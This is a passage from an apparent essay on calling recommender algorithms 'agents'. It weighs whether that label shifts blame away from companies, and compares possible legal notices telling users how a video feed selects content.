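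The other worry, raised by Timaite and Castelle, is that companies may gain from convincing the public that their models are agents, because people may then blame the model instead of the company. Chan and colleagues had already considered a similar objection, and argued that recognising agency in software does not shift responsibility away from humans. They draw an analogy to employers, whom courts can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also cite a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba about fictional AI robots, in which people tended to hold the developers responsible. That is mildly reassuring, though people may judge an imaginary robot differently from an app whose maker keeps blaming the algorithm.

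Both sides want companies to answer for their systems. They disagree about whether the word "agent" makes this harder, which probably depends on who is using it. In the employment comparison, the word draws attention to whoever the agent works for. A company that says only that its AI made a decision doesn't mention that the AI was working for the company.

### Telling users

Crook suggests that the law could require companies to notify people when they are interacting with a partly agential system, if evidence shows that clear cues lead people to act more prudently. The condition is sensible, because recognising an agent doesn't always make people wary. The runner in his example is careful as soon as she meets a stray dog, and may change her plans if it growls. But she would recognise a friend's dog as an agent just as easily, and might stop to stroke it. A notice that made a feed seem alive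 could likewise lead people to treat it as a companion.

Reading time is unlikely to be the main objection to a notice. Suppose 1,000 people each spend five seconds a day reading one, or about 83 minutes in total. If 300 of them each watch for an hour more than they want to every day, reducing that unwanted viewing by less than half a percent would make up for the reading time. Misplaced trust and misdirected blame could easily do more harm than the lost time, and both depend on the notice's wording.

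A notice could read "You are interacting with a partly agential system" or "Our company's software chooses these videos by how long it expects you to watch." Formosa and colleagues would have to call the first statement false of current systems, and Timaite and Castelle would object that it helps the company avoid blame. Neither group has an obvious reason to object to the second, which identifies who is responsible and what the software selects for. The second also gives people a reason to be careful, since they can compare that criterion with their own plans.

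The factual notice may not produce the automatic recognition that, on Crook's theory, makes people careful. Many users already know that an algorithm selects their posts, and they could learn to ignore the notice within a week. A company could test the two notices against each other and against no notice. It would need to ask users beforehand how long they meant to stay, as well as measure how long they watched, because a notice could also drive people away from videos they were glad to see.
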